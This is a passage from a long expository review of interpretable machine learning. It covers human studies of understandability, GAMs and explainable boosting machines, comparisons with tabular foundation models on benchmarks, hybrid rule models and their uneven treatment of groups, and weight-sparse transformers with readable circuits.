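Suppose a designer defines "frail" as "over 80 and underweight" and uses the word in five rules. This shortens the rules, but readers have to remember the definition or keep looking it up. Judging by these results, they might do better with longer rules that spell out the definition each time. A concept that readers already know would probably take less effort than one the designer has just invented.

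This is a problem for anyone who measures understandability by counting rules or nodes, because the version with "frail" would count as simpler. It also means there is no single number of rules beyond which people stop understanding a model, since two models of the same size can require people to hold different amounts in mind.

### How data scientists read the plots

Lay people might struggle with models that specialists find easy. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied specialists, by observing and questioning 11 data scientists as they worked and by surveying 197. The participants used two tools to look for common problems in building and evaluating models. One was InterpretML's version of the generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, so a reader can plot each feature's effect. The other was SHAP, which explains a model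 after training by giving each feature a share of the credit for a prediction.

The data scientists misused both SHAP and GAMs and trusted their output too much. The weaknesses of post-hoc explanation might account for the SHAP result but not the GAM result, because a GAM is a transparent model and its curves are the model itself.

A person can read a GAM's curve correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the world. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares several algorithms that fit GAMs to the same data. In one case, two of them led to a different conclusion from a third about whether the data contained racial bias. Each plot showed its own model accurately, so an analyst who had seen only one would not have known that another equally readable model supported a different conclusion. Models that use few features can be especially misleading, because they may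 leave out the feature that would have revealed a bias. Simplifying a model to make it easier to read may therefore make it less useful for exploring the data.

Experience seems to change how people use such tools. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, interviewed and observed 23 expert and novice data scientists. The novices acted out of curiosity, while the experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. This is a small study of how people work, and it does not show that the experts understood the models better. But it suggests that "data scientists" is too broad a group for claims about who can understand a model.

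### Choosing features that people know

A model's inputs can also be hard to understand, and researchers now have a questionnaire to measure this. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed the scale with experts and lay people, then tested it on 1,440 adults, mostly in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, such as total cholesterol, debt and a personality score.

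People rate their agreement with eight statements about each numerical feature and nine about each categorical one, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Statistical analysis sorted the statements into two groups. The first group is about what the feature means and how it is measured, such as "I know what this feature measures." The second is about the feature's link to the outcome, including whether the feature is important and whether a model should use it.

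The scale measures what people believe they understand. It has no questions with right or wrong answers, so a person who is confidently mistaken about cholesterol would still give a high score for understandability. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result perceived understanding.

Another difficulty is that the second group of statements includes "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." During development, a focus group member had suggested asking whether a feature was fair to use and might introduce bias, with postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example of a problem. Rossberg and colleagues set the idea aside because fairness is not part of understanding. With the fairness statement in the final scale, someone who knows exactly what a postcode is and why a lender might want it could still give it a lower rating because using it seems unfair. For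 numerical features, the two groups of statements correlated only moderately (0.48), so a single average can hide a large difference between knowing a feature and approving of it.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), used such averages to choose features for predicting whether a customer would leave a telephone company and whether a patient smoked. It first picked the ten most predictive features, then kept the five that people had rated most understandable. For comparison, it also trained models on the five most predictive features regardless of rating. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts both possible answers equally, on cases the models had not seen. The difficulty ratings run from 1 (easiest to understand) to 5.

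| Task and model | Accuracy with the most predictive features | Accuracy with understandable features | Average difficulty, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% | 2.15, 1.84 |
| Customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% | 2.06, 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% | 2.56, 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% | 2.56, 2.20 |

The largest loss in accuracy was about one and a half percentage points, and one model improved slightly. These differences come from a single train-test split of each dataset, so the smaller ones may be due to chance. Still, the loss seems small for these two tasks, partly because the method is limited to the ten most predictive features.

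The benefit is much less certain. There were only 54 usable responses, from people who were not necessarily the intended users, and each feature received about 13 or 14 ratings. Some ratings were odd. In the smoking data, people found hearing in the left ear the hardest feature to understand, probably because they did not know how its values were coded. Nobody tested whether people understood the new explanations better. In the smoking task, the method replaced triglyceride, ALT and GTP with waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL, which helps only readers who know what LDL is.

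The way the data was encoded caused trouble even when the features were familiar. The software had split each category into separate yes-or-no features, so one explanation included a customer's two-year contract and then listed the absence of a month-to-month contract as a reason against the same prediction. Familiar inputs also do not make a model transparent. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and using inputs such as age and waist size does not make that process easier to follow.

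### Simulated readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers are trying to replace the participants with computer models. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built CoXAM, which models how a person reasons from either a linear explanation, which lists weights, or a set of rules. It treats feature values, weights and rules as items in memory, and it has human limitations, such as failing to retrieve an item. To predict an AI system's output, it accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches an answer, so it produces a response time as well as the answer. It can use several reasoning strategies and chooses the one it calculates to be best.

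A tool of this kind could compare far more explanations than researchers could test on people, and it could show designers which ones are likely to overload memory or take too long. It is still a proxy, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice to validate proxies with human experiments applies. CoXAM's strategies come from reasoning steps that real users took, so there is less reason to rely on it for other kinds of users or tasks. Such a model also would not predict that people who see a formula overlook a tiny apartment with three bathrooms, unless its designers had included that kind of inattention.

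A language model could also stand in for the reader. If it predicted a system's outputs correctly from an explanation alone, this would show that the explanation contained enough information for the task, but it would be poor evidence that people could use that information. A language model can multiply eight coefficients, which a person might find tedious, and its training text has probably covered ALT and LDL many times. Failure would be somewhat more informative, since an explanation that a capable language model can't use may well be missing something. But people with years of experience in the field might still succeed.

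### What "understandable" can claim

The evidence indicates that lay readers with a few minutes' practice can roughly predict the output of a two-feature linear model, and that seeing its formula helps. This does not hold for the eight-feature model in the apartment experiments. The limit for linear models might lie anywhere between two and eight features, or above eight if the features were less closely related.

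These limits also depend on time and tools. An auditor with a spreadsheet could reproduce the eight-feature model exactly and run it on thousands of imaginary apartments, but a nurse with two minutes and one patient could not do anything similar. A hospital that calls a model understandable should say who has to understand it and under what conditions, and then test whether those people do.

Anyone who calls a model transparent should also specify what people need to understand about it. Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests use familiar features and are short enough that most people could probably predict their output correctly. But a judge would also have to notice that the rules, like COMPAS, leave out the seriousness of the current offence. The apartment experiments give little reason to assume that a judge would notice this without a prompt.

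## Are transparent models accurate enough to replace opaque ones on tabular data?

In the apartment experiments, people could roughly predict the output of a formula with two features but struggled with eight. Models that small may be too crude for many jobs, so a hospital or insurer that wants to replace an opaque model needs to know how much accuracy it would lose. Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature such as age or income.

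### How transparent predictors are built

A linear model gives each feature a single weight, so it cannot represent a risk that is high for the very young and the very old but low in between. A GAM can, because it replaces each weight with a curve. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, give a general form that amounts to

*g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …*

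Here *E[y]* is the expected outcome, *β₀* is a baseline, and each *f* is the curve for one feature. The function *g* converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the effects add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, *g* is usually the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a model of heart disease has a baseline log-odds of −2.0, or a probability of about 0.12. A patient's age adds 0.8 and her blood pressure adds 0.5, so her log-odds are −0.7 and her probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 0.33. Her doctor can read each term and dispute it. If the doctor thinks the blood pressure reading was faulty and removes the 0.5, the log-odds fall to −1.2 and the probability to about 0.23.

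The terms add up in log-odds, not in probability, which can mislead readers. A term of 0.5 raises a probability of 12 per cent by about 6 percentage points, but it raises a probability of 38 per cent by about 12 points.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed by Microsoft Research, is a modern way to fit a GAM. It uses boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. The algorithm fits a shallow tree using only the first feature and adds a small part of the result to that feature's curve. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, and may repeat the whole cycle hundreds of times. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for age add up to a single curve for age. In ordinary boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost and LightGBM, one tree can split on age, income and blood pressure in turn, so their effects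 can't be separated in this way.

Some effects depend on two features together. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for older patients with weak kidneys. The EBM algorithm searches for such pairs and adds a term for each one it selects. A reader can view each of these terms as a coloured grid. The algorithm also repeats the procedure on different samples of the data and averages the curves. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, and a prediction is the sum of one entry from each.

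Neural networks can also learn the curves. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, give each feature and each pair of features its own small network. They can require a curve to be smooth, or to only rise or only fall, which insurers want for practical reasons. Nobody can say what the individual weights in these networks mean, but Laub and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as the curve shows exactly how the feature affects the price.

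Decision trees and rule lists are also transparent, but a reader follows a path instead of adding up terms. The usual algorithm for growing a tree is greedy, meaning that it picks the best question at each point and never goes back. Algorithms for optimal sparse trees instead search for the best tree as a whole, with a penalty for each extra branch. Because there are so many possible trees, these algorithms calculate a limit on how good the trees that begin the same way could be, and discard them all if that limit is worse than the best tree found so far. A similar search works for rule lists, where the first rule that applies to a case determines the prediction.

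A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few features, and the user looks up the total in a table of risks. The easiest way to make one is to round the terms of a fitted model, but this can distort its predictions. In the heart disease example, if a point is worth 0.5, age gets two points and blood pressure one. The log-odds become −0.5, and the patient's predicted risk rises from 33 to 38 per cent. If a point is worth 0.25, the predicted risk is 32 per cent, but the user must add larger numbers. Newer methods avoid this problem by searching for the whole-number points that predict best.

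### Why an accurate simple model might exist

An argument for expecting simple models to do well starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a class of models *F*, a measure of error *L* and a small margin *ε*, the set is

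*R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + ε }*

If the best model is wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong in at most 21 per cent. Some researchers instead define the margin as a proportion of the best model's error. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) multiply that error by 1 + *ε*, so a margin of 0.01 would admit only models that are wrong in at most 20.2 per cent of cases.

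Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. The argument depends on two conditions. One is that outcomes are noisy. Suppose rearrest depends heavily on chance, and defendants with a certain record have a 70 per cent probability of being arrested again. The best yes-or-no prediction for them is "yes", and it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. A complicated model might estimate their risk at 71 per cent and a three-rule list at 65 per cent, but both predict "yes", so much of the complicated model's extra detail does not improve its predictions.

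The other condition is that the features are meaningful. The number of prior offences summarises much of a person's history, so a short rule can use it. A single pixel carries almost no information about whether a photograph shows a husky, so a short rule about a few pixels is unlikely to identify one.

An experiment by Liyanage and Thayasivam illustrates how varied the set can be. They trained EBMs on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. When they added a penalty for predicting high earnings at different rates for men and women, sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth. Accuracy, measured by AUROC, hardly changed, falling from 0.929 to 0.928. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who earned more than $50,000 than to a random person who did not. So two models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different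 features, though this doesn't show that an even simpler model would match them.

Under these conditions, the argument makes an accurate simple model likely but not certain. It also depends on which class of models the analyst considers. If the class contains only short rule lists, its Rashomon set may be large even though an opaque model outside the class predicts far better. Analysts can also rarely measure the set before they start. As Jabbar Zare and colleagues note, algorithms can list the entire set only for fairly simple classes such as rule lists and trees, and they tend to slow down badly as the margin or the number of possible rules grows. In practice, analysts usually find out whether an accurate simple model exists by trying to build one and comparing it with the best opaque model.

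### Comparisons with familiar models

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They used 68,500 runs in total to search for good settings for each model, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

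The absence of a strict trade-off means only that a more readable model doesn't always predict less well. More readable models could still predict slightly less well on average, or much less well on some datasets. Kruschel and colleagues also assessed interpretability by qualitatively examining the models' plots, which doesn't establish that readers could predict the outputs.

Results from the EBM software's own documentation, which Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce, show why people find the claim plausible. On the census data, the EBM had an AUROC of 0.928 and XGBoost 0.927. Both scored 0.981 at detecting credit card fraud. Logistic regression, a linear model of log-odds, was clearly worse on the census data (0.907) but almost level on fraud (0.979). On heart disease, it scored 0.895, close to the EBM's 0.898 and well above XGBoost's 0.851.

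The fraud data has anonymous inputs, a problem Lipton raised. From the EBM's curves, an investigator can learn only that some unnamed quantity raises the risk of fraud.

The largest comparison of transparent models does not include opaque ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on 137 real datasets that required predicting a number (regression) and seven on 79 that required choosing between two categories (classification). The paper counts these as sixteen methods, but four appear in both groups, so only twelve are distinct.

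In regression, the EBM ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was in the next group, with a neural GAM and polynomial regression. The difference in scores between the EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a one-line model, but the formulas did relatively worse on larger datasets, apparently because the selection procedure penalised complexity too heavily.

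The methods had no comparable ranking on classification. The EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the best method from properties of the dataset, such as its size and the balance between categories. This worked for regression but mostly failed for classification. An analyst with a classification problem should therefore try several transparent models, and a very simple one may well be good enough.

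Optimal trees had about the same accuracy as greedy ones, or slightly less, and were much smaller. They took about 100 times as long to train. For a model that a court or hospital will use for years, the extra training time seems worthwhile to get a tree that people can read.

The same study offers some evidence on the two conditions of the Rashomon argument. When one feature correlated strongly with the outcome, all the methods performed about equally well, as the condition about meaningful features would suggest. The evidence on noise is less favourable, because noisier data lowered the scores of nearly all methods by similar amounts and did not obviously help the simpler ones catch up. But Billa and colleagues measured noise indirectly, by how much neighbouring cases differ in outcome, and did not compare the simple methods with an opaque model.

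### Tabular foundation models

A fair test of the first claim needs the best opaque model available, and which model is best has changed quickly. The benchmark *TabArena* has tracked the change since 2025. To create it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or the lack of a real prediction task. They tested most of the 16 original models with the default settings and 200 random ones, and also tested each model as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several versions.

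TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model gains points when it beats another on a dataset, and a lead of 400 points means it should win about ten times for every loss. TabArena sets the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

In 2025, the best EBM entry had a rating of 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM's boosted trees and 1,569 for the leading neural network. The 240-point gap implies that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about four datasets in five. This is consistent with Kruschel and colleagues' result if the EBM's losses were often narrow.

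Tabular foundation models have since become far more accurate than both. These are large neural networks trained on a great many tables before they are applied to the user's data. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train one entirely on artificial tables. A program generates a network of causes and effects, computes the columns from it with random functions, and hides some of the outcomes for the model to predict. Given a real table with some known outcomes, the trained model predicts the missing ones without further training, but nobody can follow how it does so.

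In the first edition of TabArena, foundation models led only on small datasets. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a technical report on one of these models, the top ten were all foundation models or systems that automatically combine many models. In a table of 99 entries that Cheng and colleagues published at the end of October, their own model came 11th and the best EBM entry came 58th.

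| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Average room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

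The last column shows how much lower the best model's error was than the listed model's, on average across datasets. Elo is based only on which model won, not by how much. If the EBM had an AUROC of 0.90 on a dataset with average room for improvement, the best model's would be about 0.92. This measure may somewhat overstate the gap, because the best of 99 entries on any one dataset may owe part of its lead to luck.

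By this measure, the EBM was only 3.5 percentage points behind LightGBM, and both were far behind Kumo-Tabular. An organisation that uses boosted trees would probably lose little accuracy by switching to an EBM. It would lose considerably more by choosing an EBM over a foundation model, but staying with boosted trees would mean most of the same loss.

The EBM's disadvantage was greater in regression, where it led the other transparent methods in Billa and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that TabArena's regression tasks include physical measurements, such as concrete strength and airfoil noise. These probably depend less on chance than a customer's decision to leave a bank, so a complex model has more real detail to learn. The ratings are imprecise, though, because there are only 13 regression datasets.

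These figures may overstate how well transparent models perform. The EBM entry in the table combines several EBMs with different settings, which makes it harder to read than a single EBM. A single tuned EBM had a rating of 1,220. The entries also didn't have to be small enough for a person to follow, and a GAM with dozens of curves and pairwise interactions is hard to understand.

Other benchmarks suggest that foundation models' lead depends on the data. TabArena covers only tables in which a random split into training and test cases makes sense. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, whose 142 datasets include some where the model must predict later cases from earlier ones, or cases from groups absent from the training data. Kumo-Tabular led LightGBM by 327 points in regression and 262 in classification on BeyondArena, compared with 880 and 505 on TabArena. Their BeyondArena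 table does not include an EBM.

*When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, from the newsletter Mindful Modeler, discusses another benchmark, TabBench V2, which has 189 classification tasks. Foundation models won about 83 per cent of them. Boosted trees tended to do better on smaller tables with many categorical features, and on binary classification with more than about 44,000 rows. The benchmark only covered tables with up to 150,000 rows and didn't include logistic regression or an EBM.

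The claim that there is no trade-off between transparency and accuracy is therefore weaker than it was. Against the boosted trees and neural networks that most people used until recently, it was reasonable to say at least that the loss in accuracy was often small. The claim doesn't hold on average against the best foundation models of late 2026, though a transparent model may still match them on a particular dataset.

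Benchmarks don't test one of Rudin's main arguments, that people who can read a model find errors in the data and improve it. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models on the datasets as they were, and that better features could change the ranking. But cleaner data would help opaque models too. An analyst could use an EBM to find the errors, correct them, and then give the corrected table to a foundation model. Rudin's argument is therefore a clearer reason to build a transparent model at some stage than to deploy one.

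In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2026) say that additive models often fall short in predictive power. To avoid choosing between accuracy and transparency, they propose a neural network for tabular data that also shows the separate effect of each feature, and they report that it can predict as well as opaque models. However, these effects would explain the network less fully than a GAM's curves explain a GAM if the network also uses complex interactions that the effects leave out.

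### What a small gap costs

A difference in average error does not show how many decisions would change. If a hospital treats everyone whose risk is above 20 per cent, the patient in the earlier example is treated whether a model estimates the risk at 33 per cent or 31. A less accurate model does harm only when it moves someone to the wrong side of the threshold. A hospital could count these patients in its own records, and the count would be more informative than a difference in AUROC.

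COMPAS is a deployed example. Jabbar Zare and colleagues' study uses a version of the Broward County data that covers 7,214 defendants. An opaque model one percentage point more accurate than a transparent one would classify about 72 more of them correctly. Some would be people whom a court might otherwise detain although they would not have reoffended, and others would be people who go on to commit a crime after release. Courts may not consider the two kinds of error equally bad, so accuracy alone is not enough to compare the models.

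The transparent model could make up for those 72 errors if defendants and judges checked its inputs and allowed for what it leaves out. It would lead to better decisions overall if these checks corrected more than one decision in a hundred, after subtracting the cases in which people wrongly overruled the model. That sounds achievable, but the apartment experiments give reason for doubt, so a court would need to test it with its own judges.

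For predicting arrests, transparent models may be as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin's three-rule list did about as well as COMPAS, and Laub and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues which found that interpretable models can predict reoffending as well as opaque ones. Both results predate the foundation models that now lead TabArena, so they don't rule out a gap today. But new arrests probably depend heavily on chance and on events after the prediction, which limits how accurately any model can predict them from past records.

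### Sending only some cases to an opaque model

An organisation can also divide the cases between two models. A hybrid model uses transparent rules for the cases they cover and passes the rest to an opaque model. Jabbar Zare and colleagues give an example from the COMPAS data:

1. If the defendant has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
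3. Otherwise, if the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

The hybrid's transparency is the share of cases that its rules decide. A designer can raise it by adding rules, usually until accuracy falls too far. This seems a sensible compromise if simple rules can settle the easy cases, but people with difficult cases, who may most want an explanation, then get an opaque decision.

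The example also treats age groups differently. A defendant under 24 never gets a transparent decision, whatever his record, because every rule applies only to older people. Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested whether hybrids regularly do this. They used four methods for building hybrids and three datasets: the COMPAS data, census records on income, and an employment survey of 208,358 people. For each method and dataset, they retrained the hybrids on 1,000 random resamples at each of ten settings and kept the ones that were almost as accurate as a reference model. They then compared the share of each age group, sex and race that received transparent decisions.

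Nearly all the experiments showed large differences between groups in how often the rules decided their cases. Several gaps approached 100 percentage points, so the rules decided almost every case in one group and the opaque model almost every case in the other. With one of the methods on the COMPAS data, African-American defendants generally received transparent decisions less often than other defendants. The gaps were usually widest in the hybrids that make most use of both parts, which send between 25 and 75 per cent of cases to the rules.

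This kind of gap differs from bias in the predictions, because two groups might receive equally accurate predictions while only one can find out the reasons for them. If a court promised defendants an explanation but used a hybrid, the defendants left without one could be mostly from one group, without the usual accuracy checks showing it.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues partly fixed this problem by changing two of the methods to reject any set of rules that left a gap of more than five percentage points between groups in the training data. The gaps on new cases shrank substantially, while accuracy stayed about the same and the lists gained few or no rules. The predictions often became fairer too. One test on the COMPAS data measured how often hybrids that sent most cases to the rules identified men and women who went on to reoffend. The difference between the sexes fell from about 25 points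 to 18 when the researchers tightened the permitted gap from 25 points to five.

Limiting the gap between groups did little to make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. Among hybrids with nearly the same accuracy, some sent a given defendant to the rules and others sent the same defendant to the random forest. Such disagreement was most common when the hybrids divided the cases fairly evenly between the rules and the forest.

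## Can a language model be built so that people can read it?

Short rules can predict well from tables whose columns are meaningful, but text has no such columns. A single word is little help in predicting what comes next, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can produce good English or working code. Designers who want a readable language model therefore start with the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and change how they build or train it.

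### Why ordinary transformers are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts missing ones, usually the next. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each place in the list is called a channel. Two kinds of layers then update these numbers. Attention layers copy information from one token to another. Between them are layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies some channels by weights, adds them up, and writes a result back. At the end, the model converts the numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

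Being able to look up every weight in an ordinary transformer does little to help a person understand it, because a neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by using a combination of units for each concept. Suppose a network has two units and represents a quotation mark as (1, 0), a digit as (0, 1) and an open bracket as (0.7, 0.7). Someone who sees 0.7 in the first unit can't tell whether it comes from a bracket or a weakly represented quotation mark. The network can still work as long as few concepts occur at once, but a reader has to untangle thousands of units whose concepts overlap, and any one weight may take part in many unrelated computations.

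Ordinary neurons may be easier to interpret than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that researchers train to untangle that activity. But a computation that involves few neurons is still hard to read if nobody knows what each neuron stands for.

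### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to keep a model's computations from becoming tangled by forcing most of its weights to be zero during training. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, tightening this limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few channels, so the network was less able to spread a concept across many of them.

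The next step is to find the parts of the model that carry out a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a line of code should continue with a colon or a comma. For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest set of nodes that still reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of about 86 per cent. A node is a single neuron or a single channel at the point where a layer reads or writes it. The algorithm removes a node by freezing it at its average value over the training data. The remaining nodes and the edges between them, which are nonzero weights, form the circuit.

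### How one circuit closes a string

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but must close it with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the matching closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first layer of neurons, two respond to the token that opens the string. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both single and double marks. The other classifies the mark and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

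An attention head in a later layer then copies the classifier's value to the end of the string. A head multiplies a number at the current token, called the query, by a number at each token it can attend to, called the key. It copies values mainly from the tokens where this product is large. In this circuit the query is always positive, the quote detector supplies the key, and the classifier supplies the value.

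Suppose the query is 4, and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at the four other tokens. Attention weights each token in proportion to *e* to the power of query times key, so the opening mark gets *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + 4), or about 93 per cent of the weight. If the classifier's value is −1 for a single mark and 0 for the other tokens, the head copies −0.93 to the end of the string, which raises the score of a closing single mark. If the opening mark were double, its value would be +1, and the head would copy +0.93 and raise the score of a closing double mark.

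The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, so these parts may also have other functions. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two open brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. This is probably the study's strongest evidence that a circuit describes what the model does, since a false account would be unlikely to predict a mistake that nobody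 had noticed.

The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. Nobody has tested whether other people can use a circuit diagram to predict what the model will do.

### Does the model really use these circuits?

Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and an ordinary one that predicted the training data about equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The sparse model could still do a task with everything outside that task's circuit frozen, so the circuit was sufficient. The circuit was also necessary, because removing only its few nodes badly damaged performance.

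A misleading circuit can pass both tests. Causal scrubbing is a stricter standard. It requires that the result stay the same when researchers give a supposedly irrelevant node any value it takes on other text, and when they swap values that supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning algorithm also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95 per cent accurate, although the model could hardly have learned such a rule from the stories. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed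 about 10 nodes. A commenter on Drori's post suggests that an algorithm free to remove any combination of nodes can pick ones whose effects cancel out in just the way the task requires.

Drori also pruned models on sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Every sentence in the pruning data had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the original model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it must have matched the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences, so someone reading them would have learned a rule that the model did not follow.

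Drori froze removed nodes at zero rather than at their average, and thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though larger ones. Drori's results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. They also show why a small, readable circuit needs a test like the one with long lists before anyone relies on it.

### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, so in principle designers could recover the lost ability by making networks bigger. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

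Computing is a greater obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are fast at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block don't save any time. On an H100 chip, the hardware for dense blocks is about 16 times as fast as the hardware that could skip the zeros. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never fully catch up in efficiency and are unlikely to reach the ability of the most advanced models.

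The team would instead like to build a series of readable models to study, up to the level of GPT-3 (2020), and to explain ordinary models by linking sparse ones to them. Its post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the need to train a new model a downside of the approach, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. Advanced models may also do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a sparse model that was practical to train would have circuits too large to follow.

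### Can single weights be described?

A circuit explains one task, but a weight in it may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could capture when a given weight matters across all the text a model processes.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those places and wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, for example "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

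*recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)*

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. If the loss falls back to 2.3401 when the weight is on only where the rule applies, the recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0004, or 75 per cent. The researchers then switched the weight on everywhere except where the rule applied. They counted a weight as interpretable if the first test recovered at least 75 per cent of the increase in loss, the second recovered no more than 25 per cent, and the rule applied to at most half of all tokens.

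They tested samples of nonzero weights from two sparse models, the one by Gao and colleagues and one of Drori's, and from two ordinary ("dense") models. The table shows the percentage that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rules | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
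| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Published summaries of this study give conflicting figures. The ICML 2026 abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, both on new text. The July 2026 preprint also gives "up to 20–30%" for sparse models and 0 to 3 per cent for dense ones, but only for weights whose removal has a large effect. Its abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, with no dense baseline, and this range does not match any column of the table. The table's last column seems the best basis for comparison, because a weight can't pass it just because of a lucky choice of text. By that measure, sparse training makes many more weights describable, but at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in either sparse model still lack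 a reliable description.

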